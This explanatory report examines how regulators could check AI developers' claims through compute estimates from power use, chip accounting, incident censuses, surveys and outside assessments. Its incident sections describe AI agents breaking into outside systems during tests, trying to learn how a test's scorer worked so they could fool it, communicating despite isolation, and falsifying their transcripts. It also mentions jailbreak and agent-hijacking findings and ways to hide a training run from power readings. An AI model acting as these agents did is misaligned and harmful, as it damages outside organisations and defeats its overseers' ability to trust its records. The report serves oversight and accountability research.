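A regulator that knows a site's power can estimate how much training it could do. Write *P* for the site's power and *c* for the power that each chip needs, including its share of the server and the cooling. Then *P* / *c* is the number of chips. Multiply this by *r*, the number of operations a chip can perform per second at full speed, by *u*, the share of that speed it achieves in practice, and by *t*, the length of the training run in seconds:

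training compute = (*P* / *c*) × *r* × *u* × *t*.

Suppose a site draws 100 MW and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts (kW). The site can run about 71,000 chips. If each can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40 percent of this for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the total is

71,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

This is about twice the level at which California's SB 53 applies and about 22 times the level at which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", the EU's legal category for the most capable models.

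The assumptions roughly describe Nvidia's H100, a chip that developers used widely from 2023. Nvidia gives its top speed as 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The Congressional Research Service cites an experiment in which a system with eight advanced chips drew a median of 7.92 kW while training a model, or about 1 kW per chip. That figure must include the rest of the server, because the report gives a maximum of 700 watts per chip, or 5.6 kW for eight. Cooling and other overheads add perhaps 40 percent at a typical data centre, which brings the total to 1.4 kW per chip. Meta reported utilisation of 38 to 43 percent when it trained its Llama 3.1 model on up to 16,000 H100s.

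Meta's figures also allow a partial test of the formula. The company says its largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million chip-hours and 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Assuming 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip and 40 percent utilisation, the formula gives 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations, about 17 percent more than Meta reported. This is close for such a rough method, but Meta supplied both numbers, and an outsider would also have to estimate the chip-hours.

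Changing the assumptions moves the answer much further.

| Change to the example | Training compute |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Each chip needs 2 kW because cooling is inefficient | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Utilisation is 30 percent | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Utilisation is 50 percent | 2.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Newer chips are 2.5 times as fast and need 2 kW each | 3.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Training lasts 30 days | 7.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Half the chips do other work | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
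| Inefficient cooling, 30 percent utilisation and half the chips on other work | 5.8 × 10²⁵ |

Every result is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but two are below California's 10²⁶. A regulator could therefore be confident that this site can train a model that the EU presumes to pose systemic risk. It could not tell from the electricity alone whether a particular model had crossed California's threshold.

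By the same arithmetic, a site just below PJM's 50 MW cut-off could perform 10²⁵ operations in about eight days and 10²⁶ in under three months, so the registry can leave out data centres that matter to AI regulators. The EIA's 1 MW threshold, which excludes cooling, works much better, because a site just below it would hold about 1,000 H100s and need more than nine months to reach 10²⁵ operations and almost eight years to reach 10²⁶. However, a developer can split a training run between sites, as Google has done with its Gemini models.

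### Why power does not identify a model

The 100 MW example estimates the most computing the site could put into one model if every chip worked on it for 90 days at typical utilisation. At 100 percent utilisation the maximum would be 5.6 × 10²⁶ operations, but no large training run comes close to that level of utilisation. An electricity bill, like a cloud company's bill, does not show how much of the chips' time went into training one model.

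A ceiling is most useful when it is low. If a developer's sites together could not have performed 10²⁶ operations, and it rented no chips elsewhere, then it cannot have trained a model above California's threshold. A ceiling can also disprove an exaggerated claim, such as a claim to have trained a model with 10²⁷ operations at this site in 90 days. It can't reveal that a developer used 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations but reported 9 × 10²⁵, since both figures are well below the ceiling.

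More frequent meter readings might help regulators tell when a developer is training a model. Chips that train a model together tend to start and stop together, and Meta found that this can make a data centre's power use jump by tens of megawatts, whereas demand from customers usually rises and falls with the time of day. But operators may smooth out the jumps to protect the grid, sometimes by giving idle chips meaningless work, and a developer could do the same to hide a training run. Regulators also couldn't learn the model's name, its data or what it can do from power readings.

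### Accounting for plutonium and for chips

Inspectors of nuclear plants have long had to decide how large a gap in the books is suspicious. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Plant operators measure the material that arrives, leaves and remains, and the agency's inspectors check some of these figures with their own measurements. They use the same stock-and-flow balance as the colonial registers:

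material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Nobody can measure plutonium in a powder or a solution exactly, and some of it sticks to the equipment, so the balance seldom comes to zero even when the operator is honest. Inspectors compare the gap with the balance's standard error (σ), the typical size of gap that measurement error alone would produce.

If inspectors investigate every gap larger than 1.65σ, measurement error will trigger a false alarm in about 5 percent of balances where nothing was stolen. If a thief takes exactly 1.65σ, the inspectors will miss it half the time, because the errors are as likely to shrink the gap as to widen it. They have a 95 percent chance of detecting a theft only if it is at least twice as large, or 3.3σ.

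At a plant that handles 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year with a σ of 1 percent, or 10 kilograms, this means a theft of 33 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, so it also calculates balances more often than once a year and uses seals and cameras to detect anyone removing material. A large gap can also be innocent. In 1994 the public learned that about 70 kilograms of plutonium had accumulated inside the equipment of a Japanese fuel plant.

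Chips are much easier to count than plutonium. Each is a separate object with a serial number, so an inspector can compare the chips in a building with the sellers' invoices and the previous count. If 500 are missing, the cause is a sale, a theft or a clerical mistake, not measurement error. Seals and cameras could protect chips between inspections much as they protect nuclear material.

Computing is harder to account for than plutonium because it leaves no stock behind. Plutonium that a plant received last year must still be somewhere, but an inspector can't measure an hour of chip time after it has passed. Sensors therefore have to be in place beforehand. The inspector can then compare the computing that the sensors detected with the uses that the developer declared.

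Suppose sensors indicate that the 100 MW site performed 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, with a standard deviation (σ) of 10 percent, or 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer declares the following uses.

| | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Answering customers | 0.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Experiments | 0.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Total declared | 2.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Unexplained | 0.2 × 10²⁶ |

The unexplained part is twice the EU's threshold but smaller than σ, so it is not evidence of a hidden training run. A hidden run would have to reach about 7 × 10²⁵ operations before inspectors had a 95 percent chance of noticing it. To reliably detect a run of 10²⁵ operations, they would need to reduce σ to about 1.4 percent. That would be hard, given how much the estimates in the earlier table vary, but inspectors inside the building could remove much of the uncertainty by identifying the chips and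 measuring their work directly.

A developer could also make its declared uses add up to the measured total by exaggerating how much computing its customers used, just as a slave owner could hide smuggled people by not reporting deaths. Better sensors would not detect this, so inspectors would need to verify the declared uses as well as add them up.

### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that does both. The system is meant for countries that want to check each other's compliance with a treaty, and it covers only computing that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. This working paper had not gone through formal peer review.

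Inspectors need to check both declared computing, which a developer or country reports, and undeclared computing, which it does not. For declared computing, they need to confirm that the developer produced a model in the way it claims, and that the model, data and code have the properties the rules require. For undeclared computing, they must account for all the chip time in known data centres, then search for hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips.

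| Layer | How it would work | State of readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a protected record of what they run | Some features are already common, but using them for verification raises unsolved problems |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared use | Suitable taps and the methods to analyse their data need development |
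| Analog sensors | Sensors estimate total computing from power and similar signals, while separate trusted computers test the declared uses | Power meters exist, but tamper-proof systems and reliable analysis do not |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations privately | Ready to introduce |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Feasible with little preparation |
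| National intelligence | Agencies collect evidence from people, computers and communications | Already in use for other purposes |

Inspectors could test a declared training run by rerunning part of it. A developer normally saves copies of a model as it trains. Inspectors could take one copy, apply the declared data and code on their own computers, and check whether the result matches the next copy. As with spot checks of pollution readings, they could test a random sample of segments instead of repeating the whole run. A dishonest developer might design data or code to pass the test anyway, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks among the problems that still need research. Small differences between chips can also change the results slightly, so inspectors have to know how much variation to expect from an honest run.

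Sensors can help detect undeclared computing in a known data centre by comparing total activity with the declared uses, but they can't detect chips in a building that inspectors don't know about. To find such a building, inspectors would have to use chip sales, electricity records, satellite images, intelligence or a tip from someone who works there. Satellite images only supplement the proposal's six layers, because they are less robust.

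Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, fully built, could verify compliance on its own, and that several together would be hard to defeat because they are largely independent. That independence is doubtful for the three layers available soonest, which are whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence. Suppose each has a 50 percent chance of exposing a violation. If they are independent, at least one will succeed 87.5 percent of the time. But if all three depend on the same few employees being willing to talk, the combined chance may be little better than 50 percent. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

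The technical layers would not have this weakness, but according to the paper, a determined country could probably get around them until research and infrastructure improve substantially. A regulator checking a domestic company has an easier task than one country checking another, because it can send inspectors with a warrant, demand invoices from chip sellers and prosecute people who tamper with a meter. It could start by combining chip counts with power readings, which would show how much computing a site can do, and then ask the developer to explain how the chips' time was used.

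## Can AI incidents and AI use be counted without the developers' logs?

Chip counts and power readings can show how much computing a developer did, but not what its models did with it. In 2026 several developers' AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, got into the systems of outside organisations during training or tests. These organisations had their own records, so the incidents show how much an authority could count without the developers' logs.

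### Who discovered the incidents of 2026

| Whose systems | When | Who noticed first | Who identified the developer | When the public learned the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | OpenAI, on 20 July | 21 July |
| RubyGems, a library of shared software | From 11 May | RubyGems | Outside researchers | 11 September |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | OpenAI | 24 September |
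| Three organisations, during tests of Anthropic's models | From April | Anthropic, by 24 July | Anthropic | 30 July |
| Three companies, during a test of Google's Gemini | May | Irregular, the testing firm, by the end of July | Irregular | 18 September |

Hugging Face detected its breach without OpenAI's help. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken in, but it did not know whose it was. The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report, cites sources who said that Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI alerted the company, so the authorities heard about the breach from the victim.

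OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, while investigating an alert from the day before. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that OpenAI was investigating. The companies could be confident of the connection only after comparing their evidence.

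RubyGems noticed the attack on it at once but waited four months for an explanation. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, reproduces a notice from 12 May in which the RubyGems security team announced a "major malicious attack" and a pause in new sign-ups. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, later traced the attack to OpenAI without seeing any of the company's logs, by studying the software packages that the agents had publicly uploaded. Many packages had "oai" in the name or author field. OpenAI had also already admitted that agents on a German wiki were its own, and those agents had looked for the same kinds of files as the ones that attacked RubyGems.

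OpenAI then confirmed the finding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*. The researchers understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told the community about the attack. Willison points out that OpenAI either missed the attack in its own logs or found it and did not disclose it. Outsiders could work out whose agents were responsible, but not which of these had happened.

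The Australian government did not notice the Medicare incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent got into the portal on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented this by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of billions of training and test runs. OpenAI then took 29 days to email the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

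Staff at the agency opened the email about a day and a half later and had confirmed the weakness in the portal by 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email, or 92 days after the break-in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay and said an investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). OpenAI says its review found no evidence of access to patient records. The agency confirmed that the weakness made a break-in possible, but this did not establish everything the agent had read.

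Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a much quicker search. The company began checking its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and had found three incidents by the next day. It told the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed the incidents. Anthropic's post mentions telling the victims, the testing firm and a software registry, but does not mention telling any government.

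Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs, of which six were involved in the incidents. An inspector reading runs at random would have had to read about 55,000 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the six. Finding such rare events requires searching all the logs, which in practice means that the developer either does the search or gives someone else access. Even then, the search may be incomplete. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident that its July review had either missed or not covered.

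Google waited longest to disclose. *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (News, 2026) reports that Irregular told Google about the May break-ins at the end of July, and that Google disclosed them only after the Wall Street Journal asked in September. Google thought the break-ins did not warrant disclosure because they had caused no harm. It says it notified authorities (Hindustan Times, *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*). *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) observes that Google had until then been one of the few large developers with no publicly known lapse of this kind. Anyone who took that record as evidence of better security would have been misled.

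These discoveries were connected. Hugging Face's announcement helped OpenAI recognise what its agents had done, OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search, and Anthropic told Irregular what it had found a few days before Irregular contacted Google. Several of the year's known incidents may therefore have been discovered because one victim noticed a break-in and announced it. The number of incidents that became public in the summer of 2026 reflects when companies searched their logs more than when agents misbehaved.

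### What a census of AI incidents would need

An authority could try to count all AI incidents the way the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts deaths at work, by matching records from many sources.

| Source | What it could supply | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | The time of a break-in and the accounts and network addresses involved | Break-ins they never notice |
| Security firms | Similar traces from many victims, which may show a common cause | Organisations that do not hire one |
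| Cloud hosts | Which customer's computers made a connection | What the customer's model was doing, and traffic from developers' own data centres |
| Insurers | Dated claims with an estimated loss | Incidents that cost the victim nothing |
| Testing firms | Records of tests for several developers | Tests that developers run themselves |
| Whistleblowers | Events inside a company | Anything staff did not see or are afraid to report |
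| Developers | The agent's instructions and actions | Whatever they do not look for or choose to leave out |

The incidents in the earlier table involved nine outside organisations or services. A census based solely on victims' reports might have found only two of them, Hugging Face and RubyGems, unless some victims in the Google and Anthropic tests had noticed something. It would also have listed the RubyGems incident as an ordinary cyberattack until September.

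Testing firms are a promising source of records. Irregular was involved in incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, so one request for its records could have covered four developers. But Irregular works for those developers, and its records would help only if someone read them. Neither Irregular nor Anthropic noticed until the July review that Anthropic's test computers were connected to the internet.

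The authority would first have to decide what to count. Anthropic reported three incidents, but they took place over six test runs, and in one of them the model's software ran on 15 real systems. The same events could therefore be counted as three, six or more than 15 incidents. A workable unit might be one developer's agents entering one organisation's systems during one continuous period. This would count the Hugging Face breach once, however many agents took part.

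The harder choice is whether an incident must cause harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, defines an AI incident as an event that leads to harm, such as injury, damage to property or a violation of rights. It uses the term "hazard" for an event that could plausibly have led to harm. Under that definition, Google could argue that its three break-ins were not incidents. Jack Cable, who runs an AI security company, replied that the models had carried out real cyberattacks outside the limits of their test.

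Cable's view works better for counting incidents. It may take months to learn whether a break-in did any harm, and the developer often has the most evidence and the strongest interest in the answer. Statisticians could count every unauthorised entry without waiting for that answer and record any harm separately, just as an accident register can list a fall whether or not the worker broke a bone.

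Victims also often cannot tell which system caused an incident. A coroner can identify a dead worker, but a network administrator who finds traces of an intrusion may not know whether they came from a criminal, a criminal using a commercial AI model or a developer's own test. The Hugging Face case suggests a partial solution. A victim could send the authority the times, network addresses and account names it had recorded, and each developer would have to search its logs for them and reply within a few days. These details would link incidents to developers' logs, as Medicare numbers linked hospital bills to nursing home residents.

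The authority would still depend on the developers to search honestly. But a developer that falsely answered "no match" would take a greater risk than one that was never asked, because a witness or a later search could disprove that specific statement. The authority could also include a few queries to which it already knew the answer, perhaps from tests on computers it controlled, and check whether the developer found the matching records.

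Some events leave no trace outside the company. According to OpenAI's report, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over part of OpenAI's research systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The public might never have heard of them without the July breach.

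Employees had described some of the strange behaviour by OpenAI's agents to Reuters before the company published its report in August. OpenAI said the Reuters story contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them, so readers could not weigh one account against the other. The evidence for May and June still comes mostly from OpenAI, because the company asked the outside researchers who examined the breach to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

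Confidentiality would also have to work differently than it does in the census of deaths at work. That census can promise to use documents only for statistics because a dead worker's family already knows about the death. The victims of an AI incident may not know about it, and they may need to change passwords or repair a system. The body running an AI incident census would therefore need the right to warn them, even if it withheld the reports from prosecutors to encourage developers to be frank.

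A census built this way would give a minimum count, which would be more complete for serious incidents than for minor ones. Dual-system estimation, which uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many incidents both missed, would not help much yet. The Hugging Face incident is the only one in the table that a victim and a developer are both known to have found independently, and one match is too few to support an estimate.

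An authority could learn more by asking developers how thoroughly they had searched for incidents. Anthropic published the number of runs it reviewed as well as the number of incidents. If every developer published both numbers each quarter, using the same search terms, readers could distinguish a company that found nothing in a million runs from one that had not looked.

### Reporting duties and incident databases

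Legal deadlines for reporting AI incidents, such as California's 15 days, generally start when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that never searches its logs has nothing to report. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 54 days to document the break-in, so a 15-day limit starting then would have shortened the wait only from 83 days to 69. California's law would probably not have applied, since nobody died or was injured.

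The European Union's duty to report serious incidents begins only once a model is on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes. OpenAI says an unreleased internal research model carried out most of the Hugging Face breach. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, so the rule might still cover the incident because of that model. But a breach involving only unreleased models could fall outside the rule.

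Some victims must report incidents themselves. Under EU data protection law, an organisation must normally tell its regulator about a breach of personal data within 72 hours of learning of it. These reports could contribute to an incident census, but they too depend on the victim noticing, and many break-ins involve no personal data. California's Office of Emergency Services must also accept incident reports from members of the public, and from 2027 it must publish a yearly summary without naming companies. The summaries could start an official count, but only of incidents that meet the state's narrow definition.

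Developers also disclose incidents voluntarily. In September OpenAI released a new framework for reporting them, along with six previously undisclosed examples of model misbehaviour. Such disclosures are evidence that these events happen, but they cannot show how often, because the company chooses the examples.

Public databases try to collect the AI incidents that become publicly known. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit organisation, accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors group news reports about the same event. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find and classify news stories, so it can cover far more of them, but with less human checking.

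The OECD monitor's entry on Anthropic's case, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is dated 1 September, a month after Anthropic's disclosure and more than four months after the earliest break-in. A chart of such entries by date would show a cluster of incidents in late summer that had happened in spring. The summary is also AI-generated, and the page warns readers not to treat it as the official view of the OECD.

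Both databases rely mainly on public reports, so they contain little that journalists, victims or developers have not already revealed. The RubyGems incident could have appeared in a list of cyberattacks in May, but nobody had a good reason to enter it in a list of AI incidents until September. A rising total may reflect more incidents, more press interest or more searching by developers. The databases are useful collections of cases to study, but a regulator should not use them to calculate an incident rate.

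### Measuring how many people and firms use AI

Far more people can report AI use than AI incidents. Hundreds of millions of people know they have used a chatbot, and researchers can survey them. But developers can see what customers do with their products in much more detail than any survey could show.

In September 2025 economists from OpenAI and several universities published a study of how people use ChatGPT, which had about 700 million weekly users that summer. Software sorted a sample of roughly 1.1 million conversations by topic, so researchers did not have to read private messages. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53 percent in June 2024 to 73 percent a year later. The study left out employees who use ChatGPT through a company subscription because it covered only personal accounts, so work probably makes up a larger share of ChatGPT's total use than it did in the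 study.

Anthropic publishes similar studies of its chatbot, Claude. In its September 2025 report, computing and mathematical tasks made up 36 percent of conversations, while in OpenAI's study only about 4 percent of messages were about computer programming. The categories differ somewhat, but most of the gap probably comes from differences in who uses each chatbot, since Claude is especially popular with programmers. Neither company's figures describe AI use in general, because each company sees only its own users.

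The US Census Bureau asks businesses about their AI use in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The sample of about 1.2 million firms is divided into groups, with a different group answering every two weeks. In September 2023, the Bureau began asking firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. The share answering yes rose from about 4 percent to about 10 percent over the next two years.

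In late 2025 the bureau changed the question to ask about AI in any of the firm's business functions, and the share jumped seven points, to about 17 percent. A bakery that used a chatbot to write advertisements could reasonably have answered no to the old question, because the chatbot did not help make the bread, but it should answer yes to the new one. The old measure had been growing by only about a quarter of a percentage point a month, so most of the jump must have come from the new wording. Joining the two series without noting the change would make it look as if AI use by American businesses had risen sharply that winter.

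Surveys of people give much higher figures than surveys of firms. In August 2025 a survey by academic economists found that 55 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, up from 45 percent a year earlier. About 37 percent of those with jobs used it for work. Around the same time, fewer than one firm in five told the Census Bureau that it used AI, even under the broader question.

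Both results can be right because one counts people and the other counts firms. Suppose an economy has 90 firms with 5 workers each and 10 firms with 500 workers each. If 9 of the small firms and 8 of the large ones use AI, 17 percent of firms use it. But those firms employ 4,045 of the economy's 5,450 workers, or 74 percent. If half of their workers use AI, 37 percent of all workers do.

Workers can report chatbot use that their managers do not know about, but may not know that their firm uses AI to set prices. In a 2025 Gallup poll, about a quarter of American employees could not say whether their organisation had adopted AI. An authority that wants to know how widely AI is used at work should therefore survey both workers and managers.

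Official statisticians outside the United States already measure AI use without developers' logs. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20 percent of European firms with at least ten workers used AI in 2025. In a separate survey of people aged 16 to 74, 33 percent had used generative AI, including 15 percent who had used it for work. The firm survey leaves out the smallest businesses, which the American survey includes, so any comparison between the two should adjust for firm size.

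### What surveys can check in developers' figures

| Question | Independent source | What only the developer can see |
|---|---|---|
| How many people use a chatbot? | A household survey | The exact number of active accounts |
| How many firms use AI? | A survey of firms | How much each customer uses the product |
| What do people use it for? | Users' own descriptions | The conversations themselves |
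| How much work does it do without supervision? | Firms' and workers' estimates | Logs of each agent's actions |
| How often does it give dangerous help? | Tests by outsiders, and complaints from users | How often this happens with real customers |

A survey can roughly test a developer's claim about how many users it has. Suppose a country has 100 million adults, and a survey finds that 30 percent of them used a particular chatbot last week, with a margin of error of 2 points. That implies 28 to 32 million adult users. If the developer reports 40 million weekly accounts there, some of the difference could come from teenagers or from people with two accounts. A report of 90 million would be much harder to explain. This check is useful because companies that plan to sell shares have a reason to report high numbers.

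Surveys are much less useful for sensitive or rare kinds of use. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million users, that came to over a million people a week. A survey of 10,000 users would include 15 such people on average, and some of them would not disclose it. If one in a thousand of the other users answered yes by mistake, that would add about ten false cases.

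Health records would not help much either, because hospitals have no routine reason to record which chatbot a patient used. The estimate also depends on how OpenAI's software decides which conversations to flag, and a slightly stricter rule could lower the figure even if users' behavior did not change. To check the estimate, an outsider would need to examine a sample of conversations, including some the software had not flagged, under rules that protected the users who wrote them.

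## Can outside assessors verify what developers say about their models?

An authority needs access to a company's records to check OpenAI's estimate of suicidal conversations or a claim about an unreleased model. It therefore needs an external assessor, an outside organisation that examines a developer's models, records or staff under agreed terms. Some developers have let assessors test their models, investigate an incident on site or work inside the company for weeks.

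### Tests that outsiders design and run

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test frontier models. Developers cooperate with them voluntarily. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. CAISI's staff found two security flaws and at first thought that an attacker could not exploit them. They later combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI had also tested the product itself, which suggests that outside testers can find flaws a developer misses.

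A test result applies only to the version the assessor tested. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this, but AISI could not properly test the final version, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards now worked.

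The developer may also control what an assessor publishes. METR, a non-profit that studies the risks of frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited written reasoning, and answered a questionnaire. METR opened its results with a warning that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. The warning is useful, but readers can't tell what METR would have written if it hadn't needed approval.

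Results also depend on the harness, the software that the tester uses to connect the model to the test. The organisation ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The harness shows the model each position in the game, passes its moves back and controls what it can remember between them. ARC Prize used two harnesses to test GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it gives two main scores for the model, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

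In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains available. The difference is similar to that between a chess player who must leave the board after every move with only her notes and one who can stay at the board with her plan in mind.

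ARC Prize tested six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers. Four of these levels show the pattern.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 percent | 98.6 percent |
| High | 54.8 percent | 99.9 percent |
| Low | 17.5 percent | 98.0 percent |
| None | 35.2 percent | 96.7 percent |

Both main scores can be correct because they measure different things. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, so it compares the models more fairly. The Provider Adapter harness measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built. The two scores also come from different effort levels. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the gap is 36 points instead of 37.

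Many people nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that harness. TNW acknowledged making this mistake in its own coverage in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI had already argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) that the standard set-up understated what Sol could do. So even someone who prefers OpenAI's settings should compare Astra with Sol's higher score under those settings.

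A regulator comparing companies should use the standard score, but the higher score is more relevant to whether a model could do something dangerous, because a capable attacker would use whichever features worked best. A developer can mislead people with an accurate score if it doesn't name the harness, so a reporting rule should require developers to disclose the full set-up.

ARC Prize wrote the games and ran both tests, so its scores came from a source independent of the developer. But it could not see the hidden reasoning that the second harness preserved, and tests of this kind cannot show what a model has already done inside the company.

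### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders examine its records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra were from METR and Ryan Greenblatt was from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found and how they worked. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because the company invited them back twice.

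The agents had been taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, and many had tasks that could not be completed in the intended way. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared store of software, and about 700 joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that the agents could fool it. Hugging Face could detect the break-in from its own logs, but the evidence of why the agents did it was in their written reasoning, which OpenAI held.

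On 29 July, the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement covered 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether there had been similar incidents, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned remedies would help. A regulator would want this information to judge whether the same thing could happen again.

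OpenAI supplied about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts recording what individual agents thought and did. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the pieces of words that models process. Even if each transcript had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need some 65,000 hours to finish them all, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

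The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could by hand and found that their agents made errors, missed important findings and often accepted the point of view of the agents under study. Wijk and colleagues think a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but nobody had that much time.

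The agents doing the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but were not confident they would have caught one. Using a different model would have removed this conflict of interest, but not the ordinary mistakes.

OpenAI also chose the first transcripts, supplying about 285 that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a selection helps to reconstruct an attack but is a poor guide to how agents usually behave. For the third visit, OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, found with a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

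To test how complete this set was, the investigators then picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity. Most transcripts had small gaps, so they estimated that they could see a little over 90 percent of what the agents had done on the board. Even if all 100 messages had matched, they could have concluded with 95 percent confidence only that agents in the set wrote more than about 97 percent of the board's messages.

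This check resembles the comparison of hospital bills with nursing homes' reports of falls, except that OpenAI supplied both sets of records. Agents that communicated through other channels could be missing from both. The investigators found some signs of such channels but thought they carried only a small part of the communication.

Some agents learned to falsify parts of the transcripts, for example by making a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent, contained clear evidence of tampering. The investigators found only small experiments but could not rule out subtler tampering. An honest developer could therefore hand over its original logs and still mislead an assessor, because its own model had altered them.

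The investigators depended on OpenAI in other ways. They could request records but not search the company's systems themselves, and they could not query the unreleased model behind most of the attack. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use that model either. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and praised their willingness to help.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The investigators negotiated how to describe what OpenAI removed, and they stated at the start of the report that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. One acknowledged gap is how OpenAI had trained and used the unreleased model. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. Their report does not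 confirm OpenAI's own account of the breach, which they did not see before publication.

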